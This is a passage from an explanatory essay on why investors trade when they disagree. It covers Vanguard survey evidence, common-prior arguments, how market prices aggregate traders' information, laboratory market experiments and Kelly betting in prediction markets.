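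All the subjects made these decisions without feedback, and only one in five had a chance of being paid for them. The experiment therefore shows how people handle the problem when it is new to them. The London subjects also traded at first, but stopped because they lost money.

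## Do investors trade because they disagree, and is it reasonable to?

People in the London experiment gradually stopped trading on private clues because they lost money, but investors in real markets keep trading year after year. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, studied clients of Vanguard, a US fund manager known for cheap funds that people buy and keep. They turned over an average of 2.3% of their portfolios a month, or about 28% a year. The median client turned over 0.9% a month, and the busiest tenth turned over at least 4.9%.

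Some of this trading doesn't require disagreement. In a market where returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year, an investor who restores a 60% holding of shares every month trades about 1.1% of the portfolio each time. A retired person who lives on 4% of their savings a year sells another 0.3% a month. Together these motives could account for all of the median client's trading, but only about 60% of the average and less than a third of the trading by the busiest tenth. Even these estimates are high, because few people rebalance every month, and everyone who sells after a rise needs someone else who wants to buy.

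Risk sharing and cash needs are also poor explanations for when people trade. CFA Institute's *Disagreement and the Stock Market (Digest Summary)* (2007), which summarises an article by Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein, reports that from 1986 to 2005 turnover jumped when companies announced their earnings and stayed high for the following week. If everyone interpreted the news the same way, the price could move without any trade.

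Hong and Stein offer three explanations for the jump in trading after news. Specialists may get the news before other investors, some investors may not be paying attention, or investors may see the same news at the same time and interpret it differently. Only the third requires different priors. The first two require people to trade without considering what the other side knows, as many did in the laboratory. Some of the jump may also come from people who had to trade anyway and waited until the news was out.

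More direct measures of disagreement also rise and fall with volume, though weakly. *GIFfluence* (2025) measures disagreement by how much the GIFs that social-media users post about the market differ in optimism. It reports that trading volume is about 12% higher in half-hours when this measure is one standard deviation higher. That increase is only 4% of the standard deviation of log volume, and surprising news could cause both the disagreement and the trading.

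### What investors believe and what they hold

The Vanguard study is more informative because it matches people's stated beliefs to their accounts. Vanguard emailed a survey every two months to a random sample of its US clients. The first 21 rounds, from February 2017 to June 2020, brought 46,419 responses from people who held an average of $520,000 at Vanguard. Only about 3% replied when first contacted, and they were older, richer and more active than the rest.

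Respondents expected US shares to return 4.6% over the next year on average, but a tenth of the answers were −1% or lower and a tenth were 10% or higher. Among people who answered at least five times, stable differences between individuals accounted for nearly half of the variation in expected returns. Changes over time that everyone shared accounted for 5%, even though the period includes the crash of March 2020. Age, sex, wealth and past returns explained little of why some people were more optimistic than others.

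Optimists did own more shares, but not many more. In the simplest model of portfolio choice, the fraction of wealth an investor puts in shares is

(expected return − interest rate) ÷ (γ × variance).

With a γ of 4 and a standard deviation of 20%, each extra percentage point of expected return should add 6.25 points to the fraction of wealth held in shares. Among the Vanguard clients, it added 0.7 points. A γ of 36 would fit that response, but an investor that cautious who expected shares to earn six points more than the interest rate would put only about 4% of their wealth in them. The average respondent had 67.5% in shares.

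Part of the gap comes from errors in the answers. Giglio and colleagues measured each person's expected return in two ways, by asking directly and by calculating an average from the probabilities the person gave to different ranges of returns. Using each measure to correct for errors in the other raised the estimated effect from 0.7 to 1.2. Taxes on gains, inattention, infrequent trading and lack of confidence seem to explain much of the rest. For clients with tax-sheltered accounts who traded and logged in often and were extremely confident, the estimate was 3.6, though with a standard error of 1.3.

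A forecast affects the price only as far as its holder acts on it. People who were extremely confident in their answers moved their portfolios nearly twice as much for each point of expected return as people who were not confident. So even a perfect survey of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth, could give a different average from the one reflected in the price.

The study's most surprising result is that people whose expectations had changed a lot since their last response were no more likely to have traded than people whose expectations had not. Among those who did trade, a one-point rise in expected return went with an extra 0.6 points of the portfolio moved into shares. So beliefs influenced what people did when they traded, but something else, perhaps receiving a bonus or having spare time, seems to have determined when they traded.

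Giglio and colleagues counted a trade only if it changed the fraction of the portfolio in shares by at least one percentage point. Their count therefore leaves out investors who sold one company's shares to buy another's, which is where disagreement about particular companies would show up. Lasting disagreement also explains what investors hold better than why they keep trading. Once an optimist has bought from a pessimist, neither has much reason to trade again until one changes their mind or a price move makes one richer than the other.

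A follow-up study used the same survey to ask about ESG funds, which choose companies by environmental, social and governance standards. *Four Facts About ESG Beliefs and Investor Portfolios*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, says that investors on average expected these funds to underperform the market by 1.4%. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) says the survey also asked why people might hold the funds, and one of the reasons offered was that they might keep their value if climate risks materialise. An investor with that motive can buy the funds despite expecting a lower return, as homeowners do with insurance.

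Professionals disagree as well. *Panel Data Estimation and Inference* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Magnus Dahlquist and Markus Ibert, which found that institutional investors expect widely different returns from shares and linked these differences to asset managers' portfolios.

### An election that everyone saw

A survey cannot easily show whether beliefs cause trades, because cautious people may both expect low returns and dislike risk. In *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice*, Meeuwis, Parker and colleagues (2018) instead studied how investors reacted to the US election of November 2016. The Republican victory was public and unexpected. The night before, a contract on a Democratic win had traded above 80 cents on the British exchange Betfair. The economists were willing to treat that price as a probability because Americans could not easily trade on Betfair, so few of its traders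 had much at stake in the result.

The study used the accounts of millions of US households saving for retirement, and estimated each household's politics from campaign donations in its zip code. Before the election, the fraction of wealth held in shares moved almost identically in Republican and Democratic areas. Afterwards, households in Republican areas moved money into shares and those in Democratic areas moved money out. Over three months, households in zip codes where every donor was a Republican raised the fraction of their wealth in shares by 0.4 percentage points relative to households in zip codes where every donor was a Democrat. Over six months, the difference was 0.6 points.

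The average is small because most investors did not change their portfolios. Three-quarters of the effect came from investors who changed the fraction of their portfolio in shares by more than 25%. Total trading among these households rose, but Meeuwis and colleagues estimate that net demand for shares changed by only a few billion dollars because the trades largely offset each other. A large disagreement can therefore have almost no effect on the price.

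Republicans and Democrats might have had different reasons to hedge, since they tend to work in different industries and places. But the difference in their trading remained, though it was somewhat smaller, when the economists compared people with the same employer in the same county. In a separate national survey, Republicans became much more optimistic about the economy and Democrats much more pessimistic, while their expectations for their own incomes changed little. Meeuwis and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out every difference in preferences. The election might have changed the price of guns, for example, which would matter more to one party's voters. Still, these results are strong evidence that people trade because they interpret the same news differently.

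### Should people with the same information agree?

Most economic models do not allow for differences in belief. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) contrasts the disagreement found in surveys with the "communism of beliefs" in standard models, but notes that some of the disagreement may be noise in people's answers.

The usual defence of common priors goes back to John Harsanyi. In his 1967 and 1968 articles on games in which players have different information, he explained their different probabilities as the result of updating a shared prior on that information. Robert Aumann argued in 1987 that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

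Robin Hanson argues in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people's beliefs about where their priors came from should limit which priors they can reasonably keep. For example, if you learned that someone had just put a probe into your brain and changed your prior at random, you would want to reverse the change.

Suppose carriers of a gene start out giving a boom a 70% chance, while everyone else starts at 50%. Ann has the gene and Bob doesn't. Hanson asks what Ann would have thought before she knew who would get it. Her 70% is reasonable only if learning that she would carry the gene would have been evidence of a boom, and learning whether Bob would carry it would not have been further evidence. She must therefore believe, in Hanson's phrase, that "my prior had special origins". This is hard to believe because she and Bob inherited their genes in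 the same way, and the simplest solution is for them to have the same prior.

The argument gives Ann a good reason to distrust her 70%, but it doesn't determine what number should replace it, so two people could both accept the argument and still disagree.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are. Leonard Savage's theory of choice, on which both sides rely, derives both together from a person's decisions. Aumann had already replied, in a passage quoted by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, that people often ask experts for probabilities but cannot sensibly ask them what tastes to have.

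Aumann's reply shows that a probability, unlike a taste, can be mistaken, but not that the evidence always settles which probability is right. With a standard deviation of 20% a year, even a century of share returns leaves a standard error of two percentage points in the estimated average annual return. Two careful people could therefore differ by a few points, but not easily by the eleven that separate the optimistic and pessimistic tenths of the Vanguard answers. Differing priors are easier to defend for a new company or a one-off event, where there is much less evidence.

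Faruk Gul raised a more basic objection in 1998. Real people never went through a stage when they had no information, so an assumption about what they believed then seems to have no clear meaning. Hanson's imagined earlier stage has the same problem.

### How little common priors rule out

One answer to Gul is that a common prior can be defined in terms of people's current beliefs. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, cites proofs that people's beliefs fit a common prior exactly when they have no common knowledge of disagreement, so the converse of Aumann's theorem also holds. Lipman then shows that this is a weak restriction in practice.

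His example has a seller who owns an asset worth either $1 or $2. The seller thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is worth $1, and the buyer thinks there is a one-third chance, so the seller values it at $1.33 and the buyer at $1.67. If they disagree only because they have different priors, and both know this, they will trade at $1.50 and each will expect to gain 17 cents.

A small version of Lipman's construction produces the same valuations from a common prior. Someone draws one of eight equally likely cards, four red (R1 to R4) and four blue (B1 to B4). The asset is worth $1 if the card is red and $2 if blue. Each trader learns only which of three groups the card is in.

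| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's groups | R1, R2, B1 | R3, R4, B2 | B3, B4 |
| Buyer's groups | R1, B1, B2 | R2, B3, B4 | R3, R4 |

Suppose the card is R1. The seller sees two red cards and one blue in the group, so values the asset at $1.33. The buyer sees one red and two blue, so values it at $1.67. Each can also work out the other's valuation, because it would be the same for every card they think possible. So far, they look like two people with different priors.

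The difference is at the next level, where the seller cannot be sure that the buyer knows the seller's valuation. The seller thinks the card may be R2, in which case the buyer would think it could be B3 and that the seller might therefore know the asset is worth $2. If both follow this reasoning to the end, the gain disappears. A seller who knows the card is blue refuses $1.50, and so does a buyer who knows it is red. A buyer in the second group then refuses, followed by a seller in the second group. Only R1 and B1 are left, and the asset is then worth $1.50 on average.

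Doubling the number of cards adds another level at which the two cases look the same. Lipman proves that, for any fixed number of levels, common priors require only that nobody rules out something another person thinks possible. The result holds for models with a finite number of states.

A survey of what people believe, and what they think others believe, cannot by itself prove that they lack a common prior, because some private information, however elaborate, could logically explain their answers. In practice, whether traders have a common prior may matter less than whether they follow each other's reasoning to its conclusion, and the experiments suggest that most people do not.

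### When does news make people trade?

Different priors alone do not make people trade on news. The three log-utility traders who gave an event chances of 20%, 30% and 90% did not trade when they all interpreted new evidence the same way.

Suppose instead that only the optimist thinks the evidence is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, while the other two consider it uninformative. The optimist's belief rises from 90% to 96%, the price rises from 46.7 to 50.4 cents, and the optimist buys 22 more contracts from the other two. All three saw the same evidence and already disagreed about the event. They traded because they also disagreed about what the evidence meant.

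*Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris, 1994) derives exact conditions on people's beliefs under which new information leads to no trade. The conditions depend on how people can trade, including whether the information is public and whether people have an incentive to report it honestly. Some disagreements never lead to trade. For example, Ann and Bob might disagree about how likely a report is to be favourable. If only Ann sees the report, they could not bet on it, because she could always claim whichever result won her the bet.

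In *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, Gagnon-Bartsch suggests a way to tell which trades come from different priors. In a market where one side's gain is the other's loss, trade caused by different priors goes in the direction of the disagreement. If Ann would buy from Bob when she has one piece of information and he has another, she could still gain by buying from him if they swapped information. So if whoever receives good news always buys, different priors cannot explain the trade, but traders' failure to consider what the other side knows can.

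### Do both sides gain?

Economists usually approve of a trade that both sides want. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the case for approval is weaker when the two sides want to trade only because they disagree. In their example, two risk-neutral people bet $1 each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the chance is two-thirds and the other thinks it is one-third, so each expects to gain 33 cents. If they agreed on any probability, at most one could expect to gain.

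Their second example is a computer scientist who thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of making $10 million but does not want to risk the $1 million it needs. The manager of a venture fund thinks the chance is only 30%. He is risk-neutral and puts up the money in return for half the profit, for an expected gain of $0.8 million. Both would still want the deal if he agreed with her that the chance was 90%, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

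Gilboa and colleagues turn this into a test called No-Betting-Pareto dominance. A trade passes if everyone it affects prefers it under their own beliefs, and if they would also all prefer it under at least one shared belief. The start-up deal passes this test, but the oil bet does not.

Ann and Bob's trades can pass or fail this test. When Ann expected the share to pay 101 and Bob expected 99, she sold him 0.35 of a share at 94.50. That trade passes, because both would gain from it if they shared any forecast between about 98.40 and 102.70. When Ann expected 110 and Bob expected 90, she bought his only share for 90. That trade fails, because Ann would want it only if the forecast were above 105, and Bob only if it were below 91.67. It also leaves Ann, who tolerates risk less well than Bob, holding all the risk.

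Applying the test requires knowing what the traders hold and how they feel about risk, but not what they believe. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong propose a stricter rule, which requires the shared belief to lie within the range of the traders' actual beliefs. In a 2013 draft, Gilboa and colleagues reply that if each trader may be wrong, all of them may be wrong in the same direction. They also say that people should be troubled by a financial intermediary who can balance the books only because customers disagree. An exchange for event contracts is in much the same position when none of its customers are hedging.

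Someone who thinks probabilities are as personal as tastes will reject the test and see the oil bet as no different from swapping an apple for a banana. The test also leaves out other people, who might get a useful forecast from the price even if the bet is worthless to the bettors as a pair.

### How new assets can add to risk

Disagreement can also undo the benefits of risk sharing. Simsek (2011), in *Speculation and Risk Sharing with New Financial Assets*, divides each trader's portfolio into what they would hold if everyone agreed and an extra part due to disagreement. Chiarella and colleagues make a similar split, but Simsek uses it to study what happens when a new asset becomes available.

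Suppose two people each have a risk tolerance of 40, and their incomes vary with a standard deviation of 20 in exactly opposite directions. A new asset pays whatever the first person's income gains or loses. If they agree about its expected payoff, they can use it to remove all their risk. If their forecasts of the payoff differ by 10, each ends up with a standard deviation of 10. If the forecasts differ by 20, the two either don't trade or only swap risks, and the standard deviation stays at 20. If the forecasts differ by 30, it rises to 30, so both bear more risk than they would without the asset.

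New assets can increase risk even if everyone agrees about what they will pay. Suppose two traders disagree about the Swiss economy but not about the euro zone, and the value of the Swiss franc depends equally on both. If they can trade only the franc, betting on Switzerland also means taking on euro-zone risk, which limits how much they bet. Once they can also trade the euro, they can cancel that risk, so they double their bets on the franc, and the standard deviation of each trader's wealth rises by 41%. Simsek proves that in models of this type, a new asset always reduces the risk that would remain if people agreed and increases the risk that comes from disagreement.

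Whether new assets raise or lower risk overall depends on how much people disagree. Stefano Athanasoulis and Robert Shiller proposed assets linked to the national incomes of the G7, seven large rich economies. They estimated that sharing these risks fully would reduce the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth from 2.46% to 2.13%. Simsek calculates that the assets would instead increase average risk if the spread of people's growth forecasts were at least 2% of the standard deviation of growth. Among professional forecasters of US growth, the spread is about 25%.

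This calculation assumes that people act on their beliefs as strongly as the simple portfolio model implies, but the Vanguard clients did not. If people bet on national incomes as timidly as those clients bet on shares, the threshold would rise from 2% to between 14% and 24%. This adjustment is rough, because timid people would probably also use the assets less to share risk. But it suggests that professional forecasters disagree barely enough for the new assets to do harm.

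Simsek also considers a profit-seeking market maker who creates new assets and earns more when traders expect larger gains from trading, whether from sharing risk or from betting. If traders disagree enough, the most profitable assets are the ones that increase average risk the most.

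## How can a price contain more information than any trader has?

Suppose three traders each start out giving an event a 50% chance. Each then finds a different piece of evidence that is 7/3 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, which raises each trader's probability, and so their average, to 70%. If they have nothing to hedge and trade only on their own evidence, the contract will cost 70 cents whatever their attitudes to risk. But someone who had seen all three pieces of evidence would put the chance at about 93%.

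A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, so all three together raise them to 12.7 to 1. The probability is 12.7 ÷ 13.7, or 92.7%. This calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, apart from their shared connection to the event. If all three traders had read the same report, their combined evidence would justify a probability of only 70%.

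*Aggregation of Information in Simple Market Mechanisms*, a chapter of an economics textbook, says that a market aggregates information if the outcome is the same as it would be if the traders had shared what they know. By that standard, the price here should be 93 cents.

### How traders learn from a price

Suppose each piece of evidence could also have been unfavourable, which would have lowered the trader's probability to 30%. Also suppose the traders have log utility and equal wealth. If they learn nothing from the price, the price equals their average belief, shown in the second column.

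| Favourable pieces of evidence | Price if traders don't learn from it | Probability given all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 cents | 7.3% |
| 1 | 43.3 cents | 30.0% |
| 2 | 56.7 cents | 70.0% |
| 3 | 70.0 cents | 92.7% |

Traders who knew this table and saw a price of 70 cents would realise that all three pieces of evidence were favourable. They would all then value the contract at 93 cents and try to buy it, so the price could not stay at 70.

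To find a price that could last, economists look for a rational expectations equilibrium. This is a rule linking prices to evidence under which the market still clears when every trader knows the rule and learns from the price. The last column of the table gives such a rule. If the price is 93 cents, everyone infers that all the evidence was favourable, agrees that the chance is 93%, and has no reason to trade.

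Traders have to know which rule applies. Under the new rule, a price of 70 cents means that one piece of evidence was unfavourable, but under the old rule it meant that none was. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) assumes that traders learn the rule by observing prices and payoffs many times. This assumption is more plausible for a commodity harvested every year than for a one-off election.

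Sanford Grossman had worked out the equivalent result for shares in 1976, for CARA traders who each see the payoff with a random error. Suppose Ann and Bob both start by expecting the share to pay 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Each then gets a private estimate whose error also has a standard deviation of 20. Ann's estimate is 130 and Bob's is 124. Each gives equal weight to the estimate and the starting forecast, so on their own Ann would forecast 115 and Bob 112.

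If the two traders had both estimates, they would average 100, 130 and 124 to get 118, and the variance would fall from 400 to 133. With risk tolerances of 40 and 120 and two shares between them, the risk premium is 1.67 and the price is 116.33, which is higher than either trader would have forecast alone. If they had ignored the price as evidence, the price would have been 110.25.

The rule in this case is

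price = (100 + Ann's estimate + Bob's estimate) ÷ 3 − 1.67.

Anyone who knows the rule can work out from a price of 116.33 that the two estimates average 127, which makes the best forecast 118. Ann therefore doesn't need her own estimate. She ends up with half a share and Bob with one and a half, the same as when they had no private information.

Milgrom and Stokey were troubled by this puzzle of how information gets into a price if nobody trades on it. Diamond and Verrecchia (1981), in *Information Aggregation in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy*, object that Grossman's definition of equilibrium lets the price depend directly on traders' information, as if an auctioneer could see it. They require information to reach the price only through traders' demands, and under that stricter definition no fully revealing equilibrium exists.

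### A revealing price need not equal the probability

Even if traders can infer all the evidence from a price, the price may not equal the probability that the evidence justifies. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs in Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) studies risk-neutral traders with limited budgets who start from different beliefs but agree on what evidence means.

Suppose the traders' starting beliefs range evenly from 0 to 100% and they have equal budgets, so the price starts at 50 cents. If the market then reveals the three favourable pieces of evidence, every trader's odds rise by a factor of 12.7. The price's implied odds rise only by the square root of that, 3.56, which takes the price to 78 cents. Someone who knew how the starting beliefs were spread could work out the strength of the evidence from this price, but reading it as a probability would give a figure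 15 points below the 93% that a person starting from 50% should believe.

The price rises too little because, as Yes contracts become more expensive, optimists can afford fewer of them, while pessimists can afford more of the cheaper No contracts. To balance the market, some traders who would have bought No must buy Yes instead, which they will do only if its price is low enough. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this underreaction occurs whenever starting beliefs differ, and that it extends to risk-averse traders whose risk tolerance grows with wealth. They offer it as an explanation of the favourite-longshot bias.

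### Why would anyone pay for information?

If Ann can learn everything from the price, she has no reason to pay for her estimate. Grossman and Stiglitz made this into a paradox. Their model also has CARA traders and bell curves, and the most a small trader would pay for a report is

half of risk tolerance × ln(variance given the price alone ÷ variance given the report).

If the price reveals nothing, Ann's estimate halves the variance from 400 to 200, so it is worth 20 × ln 2, or $13.86, to her. If the price reveals everything, her estimate doesn't reduce the variance and is worth nothing.

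Suppose the estimate costs $5. If the price reveals the estimates others buy, each buyer would do better to save the $5 and look at the price. But if nobody buys an estimate, the price contains no information, and someone would gain by paying $5 for an estimate worth $13.86. So whatever the number of buyers, someone would want to change their decision. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that when information is costly, prices cannot fully reflect it.

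Their solution was to let the supply of shares vary unpredictably. A trader without the report who sees a high price cannot tell whether the report was good or fewer shares than usual were for sale. Later economists attributed such variation to noise traders, whose orders are not based on information about the asset's payoff.

This table applies their equations to a large market of traders with Ann's risk tolerance of 40. Anyone can buy the same report, and reading it reduces the variance from 400 to 200. The second column shows how much of the variation in the report's forecasts a trader can infer from the price. The last two columns show the fraction of traders who buy the report, for two levels of variation in the number of shares per trader.

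| Cost of the report | Inferable from the price | Buyers if the supply has a standard deviation of 0.25 | Buyers if it has a standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 95% | 38% | 76% |
| $5 | 72% | 14% | 28% |
| $10 | 35% | 7% | 13% |
| $13.86 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this model, doubling the noise leaves the price exactly as informative as before. The added noise obscures the traders' information, but it also makes the report more valuable, so more traders buy it, and the two effects cancel. The cost of the report affects the price much more than the amount of noise does. Grossman and Stiglitz also show that as the noise shrinks towards zero, so do the number of informed traders and the amount of trading.

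### Who pays the informed traders?

Informed traders tend to buy when the price is lower than it would be if everyone had their information, and to sell when it is higher. In equilibrium, traders who buy the report are no better off after paying for it than those who don't. The cost of the research therefore falls on people who have to trade whatever the price is. Someone who must sell shares to pay an urgent bill, for example, gets a worse price on average, and may accept that to get cash quickly.

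How well this explanation describes real markets depends on how many noise traders there are. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes them as agents whose existence theorists have hypothesised. A theorist can assume as much noise as a model needs, which makes the explanation convenient but hard to test.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, all informed traders have the same report, so there are no separate pieces of information for the price to combine. Diamond and Verrecchia give each trader a separate estimate and a random holding of shares, positive or negative, that only that trader knows. A high price can then mean either that the average estimate is high or that traders started with few shares.

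Suppose there are 100 traders like Ann, each with an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 20. If none of them starts with any shares, the price reveals all 100 estimates. If their starting holdings have a standard deviation of 2 shares, each trader is as well informed as if they had seen about 50 of the estimates. If the standard deviation is 10 shares, they are as well informed as if they had seen about five. As holdings vary still more, each trader is left with little more than their own estimate, as in the models where traders ignore what others know. Between these extremes, traders learn from the price but still benefit from their own information.

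Martin Hellwig reached a similar result in 1980 with a somewhat different model. He also pointed out an inconsistency in models with only a few traders, such as the example with Ann and Bob. The traders understand that the price contains information, but they ignore the effect of their own orders on it. Hellwig avoided this by studying markets so large that no single trader noticeably affects the price.

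### One informed trader

In 1985, Albert Kyle modelled a single informed trader who knows that her orders move the price. She and the noise traders send orders to a market maker, who sees only the total and sets the price equal to the asset's expected payoff given that total.

Suppose one trader knows what a share will pay, while everyone else expects $100, with a standard deviation of $20. The noise traders' total order has a standard deviation of 10 shares. In equilibrium, the market maker raises the price by $1 for each share that traders buy on net, and the informed trader buys half a share for every dollar by which the payoff exceeds $100. If she knows that the share will pay $120, she buys 10 shares at an average price of $110 and makes $100. If she bought 20 shares, the average price would be $120 and she would make no profit.

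Averaged over all possible payoffs, she also gains $100, the market maker breaks even, and the noise traders lose $100. With twice as much noise, she would trade twice as much and make twice the profit, but the price would be just as informative.

Informed traders can often trade several times before their information becomes public. Krause's university lecture slides, *Trading with informed investors*, cover the case where they try to maximise their total profit from these trades. Kyle found that such a trader spreads her orders over time, so her information enters the price gradually and is fully reflected in it by the end of trading.

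### Are noise traders necessary?

Breugem (2026) argues in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* that economists need noise traders only because they assume CARA utility. In a CARA market, the price is an average of traders' log-odds, and independent pieces of evidence also combine by adding log-odds. When traders have equal risk tolerances, the price therefore depends only on their combined evidence. With other utility functions, different combined evidence can lead to the same price.

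For example, suppose three log-utility traders start at 50%, and their evidence moves them to 88%, 12% and 88%. Their average belief is 62.7%, but their combined evidence justifies 88%. If the evidence had instead moved each of them to 62.7%, the combined evidence would justify only 83%. The price would be 62.7 cents in both cases, so someone who saw only the price could not tell them apart. With CARA traders, the price would be 66.1 cents in the first case and 62.7 cents in the second.

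This still leaves out what traders learn from the price, so Breugem calculated an equilibrium that includes it. For traders with a γ of 0.5 and the evidence in the first case, the price settles at 79 cents. Seeing that price moves the pessimist from 12% to 67%, but not to 88%. The traders still disagree, so they trade, and private evidence is still worth paying for even though the market has no noise traders.

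Breugem labels the paper preliminary and incomplete, and its results on learning from prices come from numerical solutions with three groups of traders. More importantly, Breugem concedes that a fully revealing price is also an equilibrium for every utility function. If the price is 88 cents and everyone knows that this means an 88% probability, nobody wants to trade, as in the no-trade theorem of Milgrom and Stokey. The calculation therefore shows only that traders without CARA utility may end up in a second, less informative equilibrium.

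Breugem expects markets to settle on the second one because it is what remains as noise shrinks to zero. But that argument assumes the equilibrium changes smoothly as the noise disappears, which Breugem has not proved for this model.

The effect is also small at ordinary levels of risk aversion. The price fails to account for 8.8% of the variation in the combined evidence when risk aversion (γ) is 0.5, 4.7% when it is 1 and 1.6% when it is 4. The effect can be much larger when traders differ. In an extreme case where the boldest traders had the worst information, the price failed to account for 60% of the variation, although Breugem calculated this for traders who do not learn from the price. Bold, poorly informed traders may therefore be a more realistic source of noise than the shape of everyone's utility function.

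### Markets in the laboratory

Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder showed in 1982 that when some traders in a laboratory market know what an asset will pay, the others can learn it from prices. In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988), they tested whether prices could combine traders' clues when nobody knew the payoff. They ran eleven markets with students, and most of the markets had twelve traders.

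In each trading period, one of three states, X, Y or Z, determined what the assets paid. If the state was X, half the traders learned that it was not Y and the other half learned that it was not Z. No trader knew the state, but the two clues together identified it.

*Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an asset that is equally likely to be worth 50, 240 or 490 francs, the laboratory currency. If it is worth 50, some traders know only that it is not worth 240, so they value it at 270, the average of 50 and 490. The others know only that it is not worth 490, so they value it at 145. If the traders don't learn from each other, the first group will bid the price up to 270. But anyone who knew that the asset was not worth 50 would pay up to 365. If nobody offers more than 270, careful traders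 can conclude that nobody has that clue and the asset is therefore worth 50.

Plott and Sunder found that prices combined the clues well when every trader received the same payment from the asset. Prices also did so when traders had a separate contract for each state, even if payments differed from trader to trader. When there was only one asset and it paid traders different amounts, prices barely combined the clues. Plott and Sunder suspected that prices combine clues only if traders can tell why others are buying. If payments differ, a high bid may come from someone with good news or from someone who receives more from the asset.

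Corgnet and colleagues repeated the two successful designs with 144 students and four times as much data. The table compares average prices, in francs, in one of the markets that had a separate contract for each state. It covers the periods in which the contract's state occurred.

| Contract and period | Prediction if prices combine the clues | Prediction if traders use only their own clue | Plott and Sunder | Replication |
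|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, period 4 | 230 | 146 | 170 | 88 |
| X, period 5 | 230 | 146 | 215 | 107 |
| X, period 7 | 230 | 146 | 215 | 98 |
| Y, period 6 | 160 | 58 | 154 | 89 |
| Y, period 8 | 160 | 58 | 158 | 107 |

In the original market, prices came close to the combined prediction after the first of these periods. In the replication, they stayed far below it. Across all the repeated markets, the average price was closer to what traders would pay if they used only their own clue. The difference in students may matter, since Plott and Sunder ran the original markets at the California Institute of Technology and the Indian Institute of Management, while Corgnet and colleagues recruited undergraduates at Chapman University. But the original result came from only five markets, so the replication is stronger evidence.

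Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022) then studied together the two features that Plott and Sunder had tested separately. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, they report that prices reliably combined the clues when each state had its own contract and that contract paid the same amount to any trader who held it. Many prediction markets have both features, because a Yes contract pays one dollar to whoever owns it.

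In these experiments, though, the clues together identified the state with certainty. Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth reported in 2018 that prices in markets with a contract for each state did not fully combine the clues when pooling them would still have left some uncertainty. The three traders whose evidence adds up to 93% would still be uncertain after pooling it, as would most people who trade on elections or company profits.

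## Do accurate traders come to set the price as wealth changes hands?

A price can become more accurate even if no trader learns anything, because trading moves money from people who judge badly to people who judge well. When traders have log utility, the price is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, so a trader who wins money gains influence over the next price.

These traders follow the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a trader correctly believes that each event in a series has a 60% chance of happening, and she can always buy contracts at 50 cents. Betting everything each time would raise her expected wealth by 20% per event, but she would have only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten events. Under the Kelly rule, she bets 20% of her wealth each time, and her wealth typically grows by about 2% per event.

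### Wealth shares as probabilities

Suppose two log-utility traders have $100 each. The optimist gives every event in a series a 60% chance and the pessimist gives each a 40% chance, so the first price is 50 cents. The optimist spends $20 on 40 Yes contracts, and the pessimist spends $20 on 40 No contracts. If the first event happens, the optimist has $120 and the pessimist has $80. The next price is (120 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.4) ÷ 200, or 52 cents.

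Someone who gave each trader a 50% chance of being right would reach the same number by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. The event is 1.5 times as likely if the optimist is right, so when it happens, the chance that the optimist is right rises to 60%. The chance of the next event is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. The traders' shares of the money equal the probabilities this person would give to their opinions.

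The match is exact because a Kelly bettor's wealth after an event is

wealth before × belief ÷ price,

where belief and price refer to whichever outcome occurred. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each opinion by the same ratio. If the second event doesn't happen, the optimist's $120 becomes 120 × 0.4 ÷ 0.48, or $100, and both traders are back where they started.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, use this to compare the price with the best trader's forecasts. They score each forecast by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.69, and lower scores are better. They prove that, over any series of events,

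total loss of the price ≤ total loss of the best trader + ln(1 ÷ that trader's starting share of the wealth).

In each round, the logarithm of a trader's share of total wealth changes by the price's loss minus the trader's own loss. No share can exceed 100%, so the price's total loss can be greater than the trader's by at most the logarithm of 1 divided by the trader's starting share.

With 100 equally rich traders, the last term is 4.6, less than the total loss from forecasting 50% on seven events. Averaged over 1,000 events it hardly matters, and the guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. But the guarantee is only relative to the best trader, who may not be very accurate. It also assumes that nobody adds money or withdraws winnings.

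Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 such traders with fixed beliefs spread randomly between 0 and 100%. The price closely followed how often the event had happened so far. After the event had happened in ten of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those whose beliefs were close to two-thirds.

### The market selection hypothesis

In 1964 Paul Cootner wrote that traders in financial markets who forecast consistently better than average would "accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight". Lawrence Blume and David Easley later named this idea the market selection hypothesis.

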